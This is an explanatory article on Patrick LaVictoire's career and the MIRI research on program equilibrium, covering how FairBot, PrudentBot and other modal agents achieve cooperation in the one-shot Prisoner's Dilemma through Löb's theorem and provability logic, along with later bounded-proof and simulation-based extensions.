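# Patrick LaVictoire: modal combat, Löbian cooperation and research at MIRI

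## Who is Patrick LaVictoire, and what problem did the cooperation work address?

Patrick LaVictoire is a mathematician who helped show that computer programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in a game where each side normally does better by defecting. He did this work between 2012 and 2014 with researchers connected to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. He joined MIRI as a research fellow in March 2015.

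LaVictoire trained in mathematical analysis. He received a PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, with F. Michael Christ as adviser and a dissertation on pointwise ergodic theorems, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Patrick LaVictoire*. Such theorems give conditions under which the average of repeated measurements of an evolving system approaches a limit from almost every starting point. The five papers on the MaRDI portal's page *Patrick La Victoire*, dated 2008 to 2012, are on or near that subject, and none concerns games. By 2012 he was a postdoc in Madison, Wisconsin. He later did applied machine learning and data science at Quixey, a company in Mountain View, California, according to MIRI (2015).

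### The game

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gains a point by defecting whatever Column does, getting 3 instead of 2 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column. If both defect, they get 1 each, though both would prefer the 2 they would get by cooperating. In a repeated game, a player could punish a defection in later rounds. That isn't possible in a single round, and standard game theory recommends defection.

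Some theorists have resisted that advice. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, and Douglas Hofstadter later called this line of reasoning superrationality. The argument is that two equally good reasoners in the same position will reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each, and both should pick the first. The last step is weak because one player's choice does not cause the other's. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) is the longer of the two papers that LaVictoire co-wrote on the subject. It treats Hofstadter's version as controversial and starts from the stronger assumption that each player has some ability to predict what the other will do.

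Letting programs play is a clean way to give players that ability. Two people each write a program that takes the other program's source code as input and returns C or D, and the programmers collect the payoffs. The economist Ken Binmore considered this kind of code exchange in the 1980s but still held that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

An author can write a program that ignores its input. DefectBot always returns D, and CooperateBot always returns C. Two DefectBots get 1 each, and neither author can gain by switching programs, because no program scores more than 1 against DefectBot. Mutual defection therefore remains stable even when the programs exchange code, but the exchange can make a better outcome stable too.

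### Cooperating with copies

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each found a program that does this. It compares the opponent's source code with its own and returns C if the two match character for character, and D otherwise. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot. A program can obtain its own source code through a standard technique called quining. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. Any other program that plays against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

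Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the construction in 2004 and named what it achieves a "program equilibrium". This is a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different program if the other player's program stayed the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which each player's move is to choose a program.

Programs that recognise each other's exact text can enforce almost any division of payoffs that leaves both authors better off than mutual defection. Suppose programs may randomise, and one always cooperates while the other cooperates three times in four. Their authors then average 1.5 and 2.25 respectively. If each program defects whenever the other's text has changed, an author who deviates gets at most 1, so this unequal division is also an equilibrium.

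CliqueBot cooperates only with copies of itself. Adding a space, renaming a variable or writing the same algorithm in another language makes the match fail. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that its two inventors' versions would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee specified it in the language of recursion theory. A program's author can add a list of approved opponents, but must then foresee every partner.

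In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants relied on crude text matching, cooperating with any program whose code contained a particular string meant to announce cooperation. Filan suspects that this rule does not quite make sense. A program can contain the string and defect anyway. Filan still thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when there is little computing power for analysing the opponent.

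The obvious alternative is to check what the opponent's code does rather than how it looks. Suppose program A runs program B, with A's own code as B's input, and copies whatever B returns. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot. But if B does the same, running B on A requires running A on B, which requires running B on A again, so neither program ever returns an answer.

Looking for a pair of answers that fit together, instead of running the programs, does not help either. If each program copies the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If A copies B while B does the opposite of A, no pair fits. Barasz and colleagues raise this difficulty against an earlier proposal by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, which searches for such pairs, called fixed points.

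### Proof instead of simulation

A proof can show what a program does without anyone having to run it. For example, DefectBot's single instruction is enough to prove that it returns D on every input, however long or complicated. LaVictoire and his co-authors had programs search for proofs about each other.

Their proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express statements about programs and proofs, because Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a number to every sentence and every proof, and the same coding works for programs. "Program X returns C on input Y" then becomes a statement about numbers, as does "PA proves P", which logicians write □P and pronounce "box P".

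If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it is the reason for a series of stronger systems. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For example, PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that there is no PA-proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so ruling out such a proof would establish PA's consistency. PA+1 can rule it out immediately because it has PA's consistency as an axiom.

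The remaining ingredient is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

*If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.*

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P is true") only when it also proves P, even though we might expect everything PA proves to be true. For example, let P be 0 = 1. If PA proved "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove this implication.

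A small program shows how the theorem can be useful. Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, presented it as a puzzle in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). The program, A, checks every proof up to some enormous length, looking for a proof that A returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't. The puzzle is to work out what A returns.

A returns 1, although either answer looks coherent at first. Setting aside the length limit for now, let P be the sentence "A returns 1". A's code implies that if PA proves P, then A will find the proof and return 1. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so A finds a proof and returns 1.

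No similar argument shows that A returns 0. A returns 0 only if P has no proof, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without also proving its own consistency. The length limit must be large enough to allow the proof, and the argument then uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.

### How the result came about

Slepnev's post then considered a harder puzzle, in which two programs each look for a proof that both return the same value and cooperate if they find one. This formalized a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had suggested informally. Slepnev gave a tentative argument from Löb's theorem that the two programs would cooperate even if they used different proof systems and different length limits, but warned that the argument came after four days of studying the subject. FairBot is the program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its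 opponent cooperates with it. Slepnev later proved in an unpublished draft that two copies of FairBot cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce the proof with permission.

LaVictoire came to the cooperation work through decision theory. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation*, a history of the result based on conversations with the contributors, begins with two posts that formalised a proposal called updateless decision theory. Slepnev wrote the first in December 2011, and Nisan Stiennon, a Stanford graduate student, wrote the second in February 2012. The posts prompted LaVictoire to try the same for Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory, and by April 2012 he thought he had something close to a formal version. Both theories concern agents whose choices others can predict. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if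 it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

The academic literature played little part at this stage. Slepnev had asked LaVictoire to search for earlier work on programs that cooperate by recognising their own code. LaVictoire did not find Tennenholtz's paper, and Slepnev came across it while looking for something else.

LaVictoire's algorithm, later named Masquerade, tries on simple strategies as if they were masks. It searches for a proof of how the opponent would play against each mask and picks the mask with the best result. It then searches for a proof that the opponent will play against Masquerade as it would against that mask. Other researchers hardly reacted at first. In July 2012, on a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, LaVictoire sought out Yudkowsky, Stiennon and Paul Christiano, a graduate student in computer science at Berkeley, and their response encouraged him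 to continue.

In August Slepnev pointed out a fatal flaw. Masquerade was supposed to cooperate with FairBot, which requires FairBot to prove that Masquerade will settle on a cooperative mask. The proof has to rule out some other mask earning 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperates. This means proving that FairBot is unexploitable, which depends on the consistency of FairBot's own proof system, and the system cannot prove its own consistency.

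LaVictoire found a fix in September. The new Masquerade moves from PA to PA+1, PA+2 and so on, so at each step it can use the consistency of the systems below. It defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot and cooperates with itself. It also cooperates with some more complicated variants of FairBot, but not with the original. LaVictoire began drafting a paper, and Slepnev pressed for a result showing that the program was in some sense the best possible. In October LaVictoire noticed that Masquerade failed the standard he had proposed.

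In April 2013, LaVictoire gave a tutorial on Masquerade at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley. The participants' changes to Masquerade led to the idea of a modal agent, a program whose choice depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's choices against it and against simpler modal agents. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, both Google engineers, wrote software that calculates how any two reasonably simple modal agents will play against each other, without searching for proofs. The group found nothing better than Masquerade until it had this software. Near the end of the workshop, Christiano devised PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

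LaVictoire posted a draft on the discussion site LessWrong in June 2013. In September the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that one claim, about the limits of unexploitable agents, was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected. Herreshoff worked on a repair, but it grew so long that LaVictoire removed the proof. In December Benja Fallenstein, a graduate student at Bristol at the time of the workshop, found a more fundamental problem. The draft did not adequately show that the play between two modal agents depends only on their logical descriptions, and without that, nobody could calculate a match from the descriptions alone. Fallenstein supplied corrections, and LaVictoire put the revised paper online in January 2014.

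### Two papers

The January 2014 paper lists its six authors alphabetically: Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky. The order therefore doesn't show who did what, although MIRI called Barasz the "lead author" when it announced in 2015 that he would join its staff. According to MIRI's history, LaVictoire wrote the early draft and took it through the later revisions.

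LaVictoire is first author of the second paper, which a workshop at AAAI-14, a large AI conference, accepted later in 2014. MIRI's announcement, *New Paper*, describes it as essentially a shortened version of the first. The second paper keeps the proofs for FairBot and PrudentBot but drops the general theory of modal agents and the discussion of optimality. In it, LaVictoire gives Quixey's address, and only Fallenstein and Yudkowsky give MIRI's. Both papers acknowledge MIRI for hosting the April workshop, as well as a National Science Foundation grant that paid for part of LaVictoire's time on the project.

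## How do programs that read each other's code come to cooperate?

### FairBot

FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The sentence it tries to prove mentions FairBot, so FairBot needs its own code, which it gets by quining.

Barasz and colleagues mostly ignore limits on proof length and let their agents search all possible proofs. *Modal combat*, an introduction on the mathematics website Arbital, describes the players as having a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. No computer can do this, but the assumption simplifies the logic, and a large enough limit on proof length gives the same results.

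Suppose two people write FairBot independently, in different languages. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves A, so □A → B. FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves B, so □B → A. PA can prove both implications from the programs' code, and the rest takes four steps:

1. (□A → B) and (□B → A), from the code.
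2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two implications.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof that both programs cooperate can be turned into a proof about each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Every line is a theorem of PA. Line 4 has the form Löb's theorem requires, "if PA proves P, then P", where P is "both programs cooperate". Since PA proves line 5, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both return C.

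When the two programs are exact copies, A and B are in effect the same sentence, and the proof needs only one application of Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues also give this shorter proof, but they prefer the longer one because it doesn't depend on the programs being identical.

The two FairBots do not need the same proof system. One can search for proofs in PA+1 while the other uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so both can prove line 5.

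### Why they do not both defect

Mutual defection looks just as stable at first, with each program defecting because the other does. To prove it in the same way, we would need a version of line 4 for defection: "if PA proves that both defect, then both defect."

PA cannot prove this. Suppose PA proves that FairBot 2 defects. That proof doesn't affect FairBot 1, because its code searches only for a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates. FairBot 1 defects only if no such proof exists. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both that FairBot 2 defects and that it cooperates, so we can rule out a proof of cooperation only by assuming that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied without line 4. LaVictoire gave essentially this explanation when he announced the draft in June 2013.

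The outcome therefore depends on which action needs a proof. A program could instead defect if it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise. Unlike FairBot, this program cooperates by default, but if two of them play each other, both defect, because the five lines also hold with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

### What FairBot guarantees

If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then FairBot is unexploitable, because it returns C only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates.

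This also makes a pair of FairBots a program equilibrium. An opponent could score 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens, so no program can score more than the 2 that another FairBot gets.

FairBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on its proof system being sound. Suppose a FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. FairBot can then prove from the axiom that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates too. The opponent defects, and FairBot's author gets 0.

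### Should a program cooperate with CooperateBot?

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. FairBot gets a payoff of 2, but could have gotten 3 without risk by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault and defend their view with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, but would rather stay at home and not infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, though it almost certainly won't mutate. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot by staying mild, and you would "cooperate" by going out and spreading it. Yet nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends because the virus stayed mild.

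The world does not come divided into agents and everything else. LaVictoire observes that any natural phenomenon that does not predict your actions can be treated as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and that a program should not make concessions to rocks for not falling on it. But Barasz and colleagues accept that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

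Some readers have the opposite intuition, which LaVictoire and colleagues put as a question: isn't it "a feature, not a bug" that FairBot cooperates even with agents that blindly trust it? *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post about a variant of FairBot, likewise says the program deserves its name because it cooperates with CooperateBot when it could exploit it.

Much of this disagreement is about what the payoffs include. If you care about the other player, you may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, and LaVictoire notes that the game is then not a true Prisoner's Dilemma. If the payoffs already include everything you care about, getting 3 by exploiting them is better than getting 2 by cooperating. The intuition in FairBot's favour is strongest when we imagine a trusting person behind CooperateBot and read the payoffs as money, which leaves out our concern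 for that person.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X exactly when two things hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot: it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It also requires proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which screens out opponents that would cooperate with anyone. CooperateBot fails this second requirement, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

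The DefectBot test uses PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 can rule out such a proof but PA cannot. If the test used PA, FairBot would fail it and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. PrudentBot would also defect against its own copies, because it too defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

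FairBot passes the DefectBot test when the test uses PA+1, and PA can verify that it does. PA can therefore prove that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot's rule is the same with the names exchanged, so the five-line proof applies and they cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate by the same reasoning.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. In the exact definition that Barasz and colleagues give, an agent X is modal if its choice against any opponent Z follows a rule of the form

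*X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ)*

where Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents. In the formula φ, every statement about Z must stand inside a box, so X can respond to what is provable about Z but not directly to what Z does.

Each agent has a rank, which prevents these references from being circular. An agent may refer only to third programs of lower rank, so an agent of rank 0 refers to none. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot.

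In this notation FairBot's formula is □(Z cooperates with FairBot). PrudentBot's is

*□(Z cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → Z defects against DefectBot)*

The symbol ⊥ stands for a false sentence such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. PA+1 adds the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA. Proving something in PA+1 is the same as proving in PA that it follows from ¬□⊥, so one kind of box can express both tests.

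When two modal agents play each other, each agent's formula refers to the other's choice. Substituting one formula into the other gives a sentence p that is equivalent to some formula containing p. For FairBot against itself, this is p ↔ □p.

Without boxes, such an equation may have more than one solution, as when two programs copy each other (p ↔ p), or none, as when a copier faces its opposite (p ↔ ¬p). The modal fixed-point theorem, an established result of provability logic, guarantees a solution when every p on the right-hand side is inside a box, and PA proves any two solutions equivalent. Barasz and colleagues use this to show that the outcome of every match between modal agents depends only on their formulas, not on how their code is written. Fallenstein had found this step inadequate in the 2013 draft.

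### Calculating a match

Modal combat means games between modal agents. Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, sets out a method that gives the outcome by working upwards through numbered levels, with one rule:

*At level n, □P is true if P is true at every level below n.*

There are no levels below 0, so every □P is true at level 0, even when P is false. This determines each program's choice at level 0, which determines the boxes at level 1, and so on. Each box depends only on lower levels, so every value is determined, which also shows why the equations have exactly one solution.

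Level 0 is an imaginary case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. We take all these systems to be consistent, so the actual outcome is the one that persists at high levels.

The table gives the choices for five matches, with the choice of the program named first on the left.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
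|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |

Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula is □(DefectBot cooperates). Any formula that starts with □ is true at level 0, so FairBot cooperates there. At level 1, the formula is true only if DefectBot cooperated at level 0. DefectBot defected, so FairBot defects at level 1 and every level after it.

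PrudentBot takes one level longer to defect against CooperateBot. CooperateBot always cooperates with PrudentBot, so only the DefectBot test matters. That test checks whether PA proves "if PA is consistent, then CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". Since CooperateBot never defects, PA could prove this only by proving its own inconsistency, so the test reduces to □□⊥. This formula is true at level 0, as every boxed formula is. It is also true at level 1, because □⊥ is true at level 0. But □⊥ is false at level 1, so □□⊥ is false at level 2 and above.

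When PrudentBot plays FairBot, its DefectBot test concerns the second row of the table. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every level from 1 up, where PA is consistent, so it passes the test at every level. PrudentBot therefore cooperates at each level if FairBot cooperated at all lower levels, and FairBot likewise cooperates if PrudentBot did. Both cooperate at level 0, so they cooperate at every level.

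The levels also show which system proves each result. PA proves that a program makes a choice if the choice is the same at every level, PA+1 if it holds from level 1 upwards, and PA+2 if it holds from level 2 upwards. PA therefore proves that two FairBots cooperate, but proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires PA+1, and proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

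The method also settles a version of the match between a copier and its opposite. In this version, FairBot plays a program that cooperates exactly when PA does *not* prove that its opponent cooperates. The choices, with FairBot's first, are (C, D) at level 0, (D, D) at level 1, and (D, C) at every level from 2 upwards, so FairBot ends up exploiting the other program.

A comment under the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a case where PrudentBot is stricter than it needs to be. The opponent in this case cooperates exactly when PA proves that PA proves that the other player cooperates. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but against DefectBot it starts defecting only at level 2. PA+1 therefore cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the DefectBot test would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues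 note more generally that using a stronger system for this test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming exploitable.

The values stop changing after a number of levels that depends on how many boxes the formulas contain, so a computer can finish the calculation. It could still be slow for long formulas. According to *A primer on provability logic*, deciding what this logic proves is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the formulas for these agents are short, and Barasz and Herreshoff's program was fast enough to check the paper's examples.

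### Why PrudentBot needs a third program

The DefectBot test can look arbitrary, because it makes PrudentBot's move depend on how its opponent would act against a program that isn't playing. In the comments under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, one reader calls the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked", and another agrees.

Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents need some such reference, because no agent of rank 0 achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose X has rank 0 and X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so such a proof exists. PA can check that proof, so it can also prove that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X.

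An agent X of rank 0 has only one input, which is whether its opponent cooperates with it. PA proves that FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with X, so X's formula must give the same result for both. Since X cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. The two opponents differ only in how they treat other agents. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and FairBot does not, so PrudentBot can tell them apart because it checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot.

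In the discussion under the Payorian post, its writer tried to do without the third program. The writer proposed a PrudentBot that would consider its opponent's reply twice, once assuming a proof that PrudentBot cooperates and once assuming a proof that it defects. It would cooperate if the opponent cooperated in the first case and defected in the second. The writer later found that the proof of cooperation with FairBot failed because it needed a further assumption of consistency inside the imagined case. The rank-0 theorem also rules out the proposal. Barasz and colleagues show that an agent that reasons about its own choice, as this one does, can do nothing that a modal agent of the same rank cannot.

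## Is there a best program, and does the result hold for realistic agents?

PrudentBot improves on FairBot, but no program is best against unrestricted opponents. For any program X, an opponent could defect against X and cooperate with every other program. X then gets at most 1, while another program could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore asked whether PrudentBot was at least the best modal agent, and found three obstacles.

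### TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot

TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot passes this test and gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot fails it and gets 1 because both sides defect. Nobody trying to win would submit TrollBot, but it is a legitimate modal agent. The problem is also general, because whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can match every rival's score against every opponent.

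JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two programs make the same choice against every opponent. But JustBot's choice doesn't depend on how X treats JustBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code therefore defects against JustBot, which still cooperates, and gets 3 points. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents respond to an opponent's behaviour rather than the text of its code. A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with JustBot, so it gets 2 points when it could have had 3 without risk.

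Each modal agent looks only a limited distance up the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, and WaitFairBot exploits this limit. For a chosen number K, it cooperates exactly when PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They left out the proof because it "ballooned this section out of proportion", but sketched it in a footnote.

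The method of levels from the previous section shows why the claim is true. At levels 0 to K, "PA+K is consistent" is false, so WaitFairBot defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. A modal agent's choice at level K depends only on what happened at lower levels, so it treats WaitFairBot at that level exactly as it treats DefectBot. If K is large enough, the agent defects. WaitFairBot cooperates from level K+1 onwards only if its opponent cooperated at level K, so it never cooperates with this agent.

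A more patient FairBot, which searches for proofs in PA+(K+1), does better because it reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot, but both defect if WaitFairBot's K is one higher. WaitFairBot itself is not a strong entry, since two copies of it defect against each other.

LaVictoire concluded in his 2013 announcement that modal agents are probably too narrow a class for formalising better decision theories. One suggestion in the paper is to let programs reason about all possible opponents at once. Such a program could cooperate with an opponent if it proves that the opponent cooperates with it and is unexploitable. The group listed as an open question whether there is a useful definition of "best" for modal agents.

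### The tit-for-tat objection

A reader of LaVictoire's announcement described a family of opponents that imitate tit-for-tat in a single round. The level-0 program is CooperateBot. Each higher-level program simulates its opponent playing against the program one level down and copies the opponent's move.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, the level-0 program, and gets 3. The level-1 program simulates this match and defects, so PrudentBot defects too and each side gets 1. Each higher-level program copies that defection, with the same result. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the level-1 program cooperates with FairBot, and both sides get 2 at every level. PrudentBot outscores FairBot on average only if more than half of these opponents are at level 0. As the reader pointed out, an agent can get cooperation at the higher levels only by accepting a lower payoff at some level than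 it could get there.

Barasz and colleagues did not answer this objection directly, but they defended PrudentBot more generally as "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. They expected some opponents to ignore predictions altogether, like CooperateBot, and others to use them sensibly, like FairBot. They thought programs like TrollBot and JustBot should not arise naturally. They presented this as an intuition that they would like to see made formal.

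The defence works well against TrollBot, but less well against the tit-for-tat programs. These are short and easy to write, and their policy of judging an opponent by how it treats a defenceless player is reasonable. They fall outside the modal class only because they respond to what the opponent does rather than to what can be proved about it.

### What the model leaves out

The paper asks whether its results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers "no, not yet". The programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and even the versions with a limit on proof length might need impossibly long computations. LaVictoire and his coauthors see only a slight analogy with people reading each other's intentions and a closer one with governments and corporations, but they would not apply the theorems straightforwardly to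 either.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an easy case because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. If two programs have to divide a surplus, and each prefers a different split, programs modelled on FairBot can confirm that they have both accepted a particular split, but the theory doesn't specify which one to aim for. When three players divide a prize by majority vote, any two can shut out the third. If programs could reason with probabilities, there would be more possible bargains. The paper leaves all of these cases open.

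The assumption of perfect code exchange is easier to relax. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each program only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. They prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, and neither picks a program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, played without any exchange of code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

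Programs can cooperate with only partial information about their opponent. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a library of eight programs, each of which cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the programs required 80% confidence and the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed 14% of the uncertainty removed, and programs that required certainty needed the opponent's exact identity. These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, described below.

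### Proofs of limited length

Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, and Barasz and colleagues did not work out the details for programs with a limited search. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, gave a bounded form of Löb's theorem that applies to FairBot. A journal version followed in 2019.

Two FairBots that check only proofs of up to k characters will cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each waits for a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, until they reach the limit and defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or had no valid argument for the right one.

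Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form needed here, Critch's theorem is:

*If the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.*

Let p(k) be the statement "two FairBots with limit k cooperate with each other". FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate. The theorem requires this implication, so the two FairBots cooperate whenever k is large enough.

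The regress fits within the length limit because one general argument covers all values of k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, and a limit of one million characters takes only seven digits to write. The proof system must allow compact notation for numbers and abbreviations within proofs. Turning a proof into a statement about proofs must also not lengthen it too much. Critch argues that in a well-designed system, the length should grow only in proportion to the original proof's length.

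The theorem extends to pairs of different programs. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it can find a proof, within its search limit, that its opponent cooperates. This limit is a basic limit plus an amount, set by the function G, that increases with the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once their basic limits pass some threshold.

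Critch gives no figure for the threshold. The search remains hopeless in practice, because the program checks proofs one by one and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues work with the same kind of program and also call the search computationally impractical. They prove how each match ends instead of running the programs. Their proofs fill about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the proofs.

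PrudentBot is harder to adapt than FairBot because of its DefectBot test, which PA+1 settles when proofs can be any length. When length is limited, testing a FairBot requires a proof that no short proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists. Such a proof always exists, since one could list and check every candidate, but even the shortest one might be much longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to an open problem about the length of a system's shortest proof that it contains no contradiction of up to n characters. Nobody knows whether about n characters are enough, and the cooperation thresholds above assume that they are not.

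The same authors did settle a related match, between a FairBot with limit k and a program with the same limit that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof in their system into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates. The method of levels gives the same result for unlimited proofs.

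### Simulation instead of proof

Caspar Oesterheld published a program in 2019 that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with its own code as input, and copies the result. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another, but every run has a chance ε of stopping. If ε is 5%, the chain lasts 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and every run before it copies that result, so both programs cooperate.

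DefectBot gets 3 from this program with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. With the payoffs used here, defection is no better than cooperation if ε is at most one half. But the program is still exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot.

The simulator's small chance of cooperating with DefectBot determines which proof-based programs it can cooperate with. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulator and FairBot cooperate. If PA proves that the simulator cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and the simulator copies it. PA can verify this chain, so Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation. PrudentBot, however, defects against the simulator, because the simulator defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld loosens PrudentBot's test so that an opponent passes if it defects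 against DefectBot with at least some set probability. If that probability is no higher than 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate.

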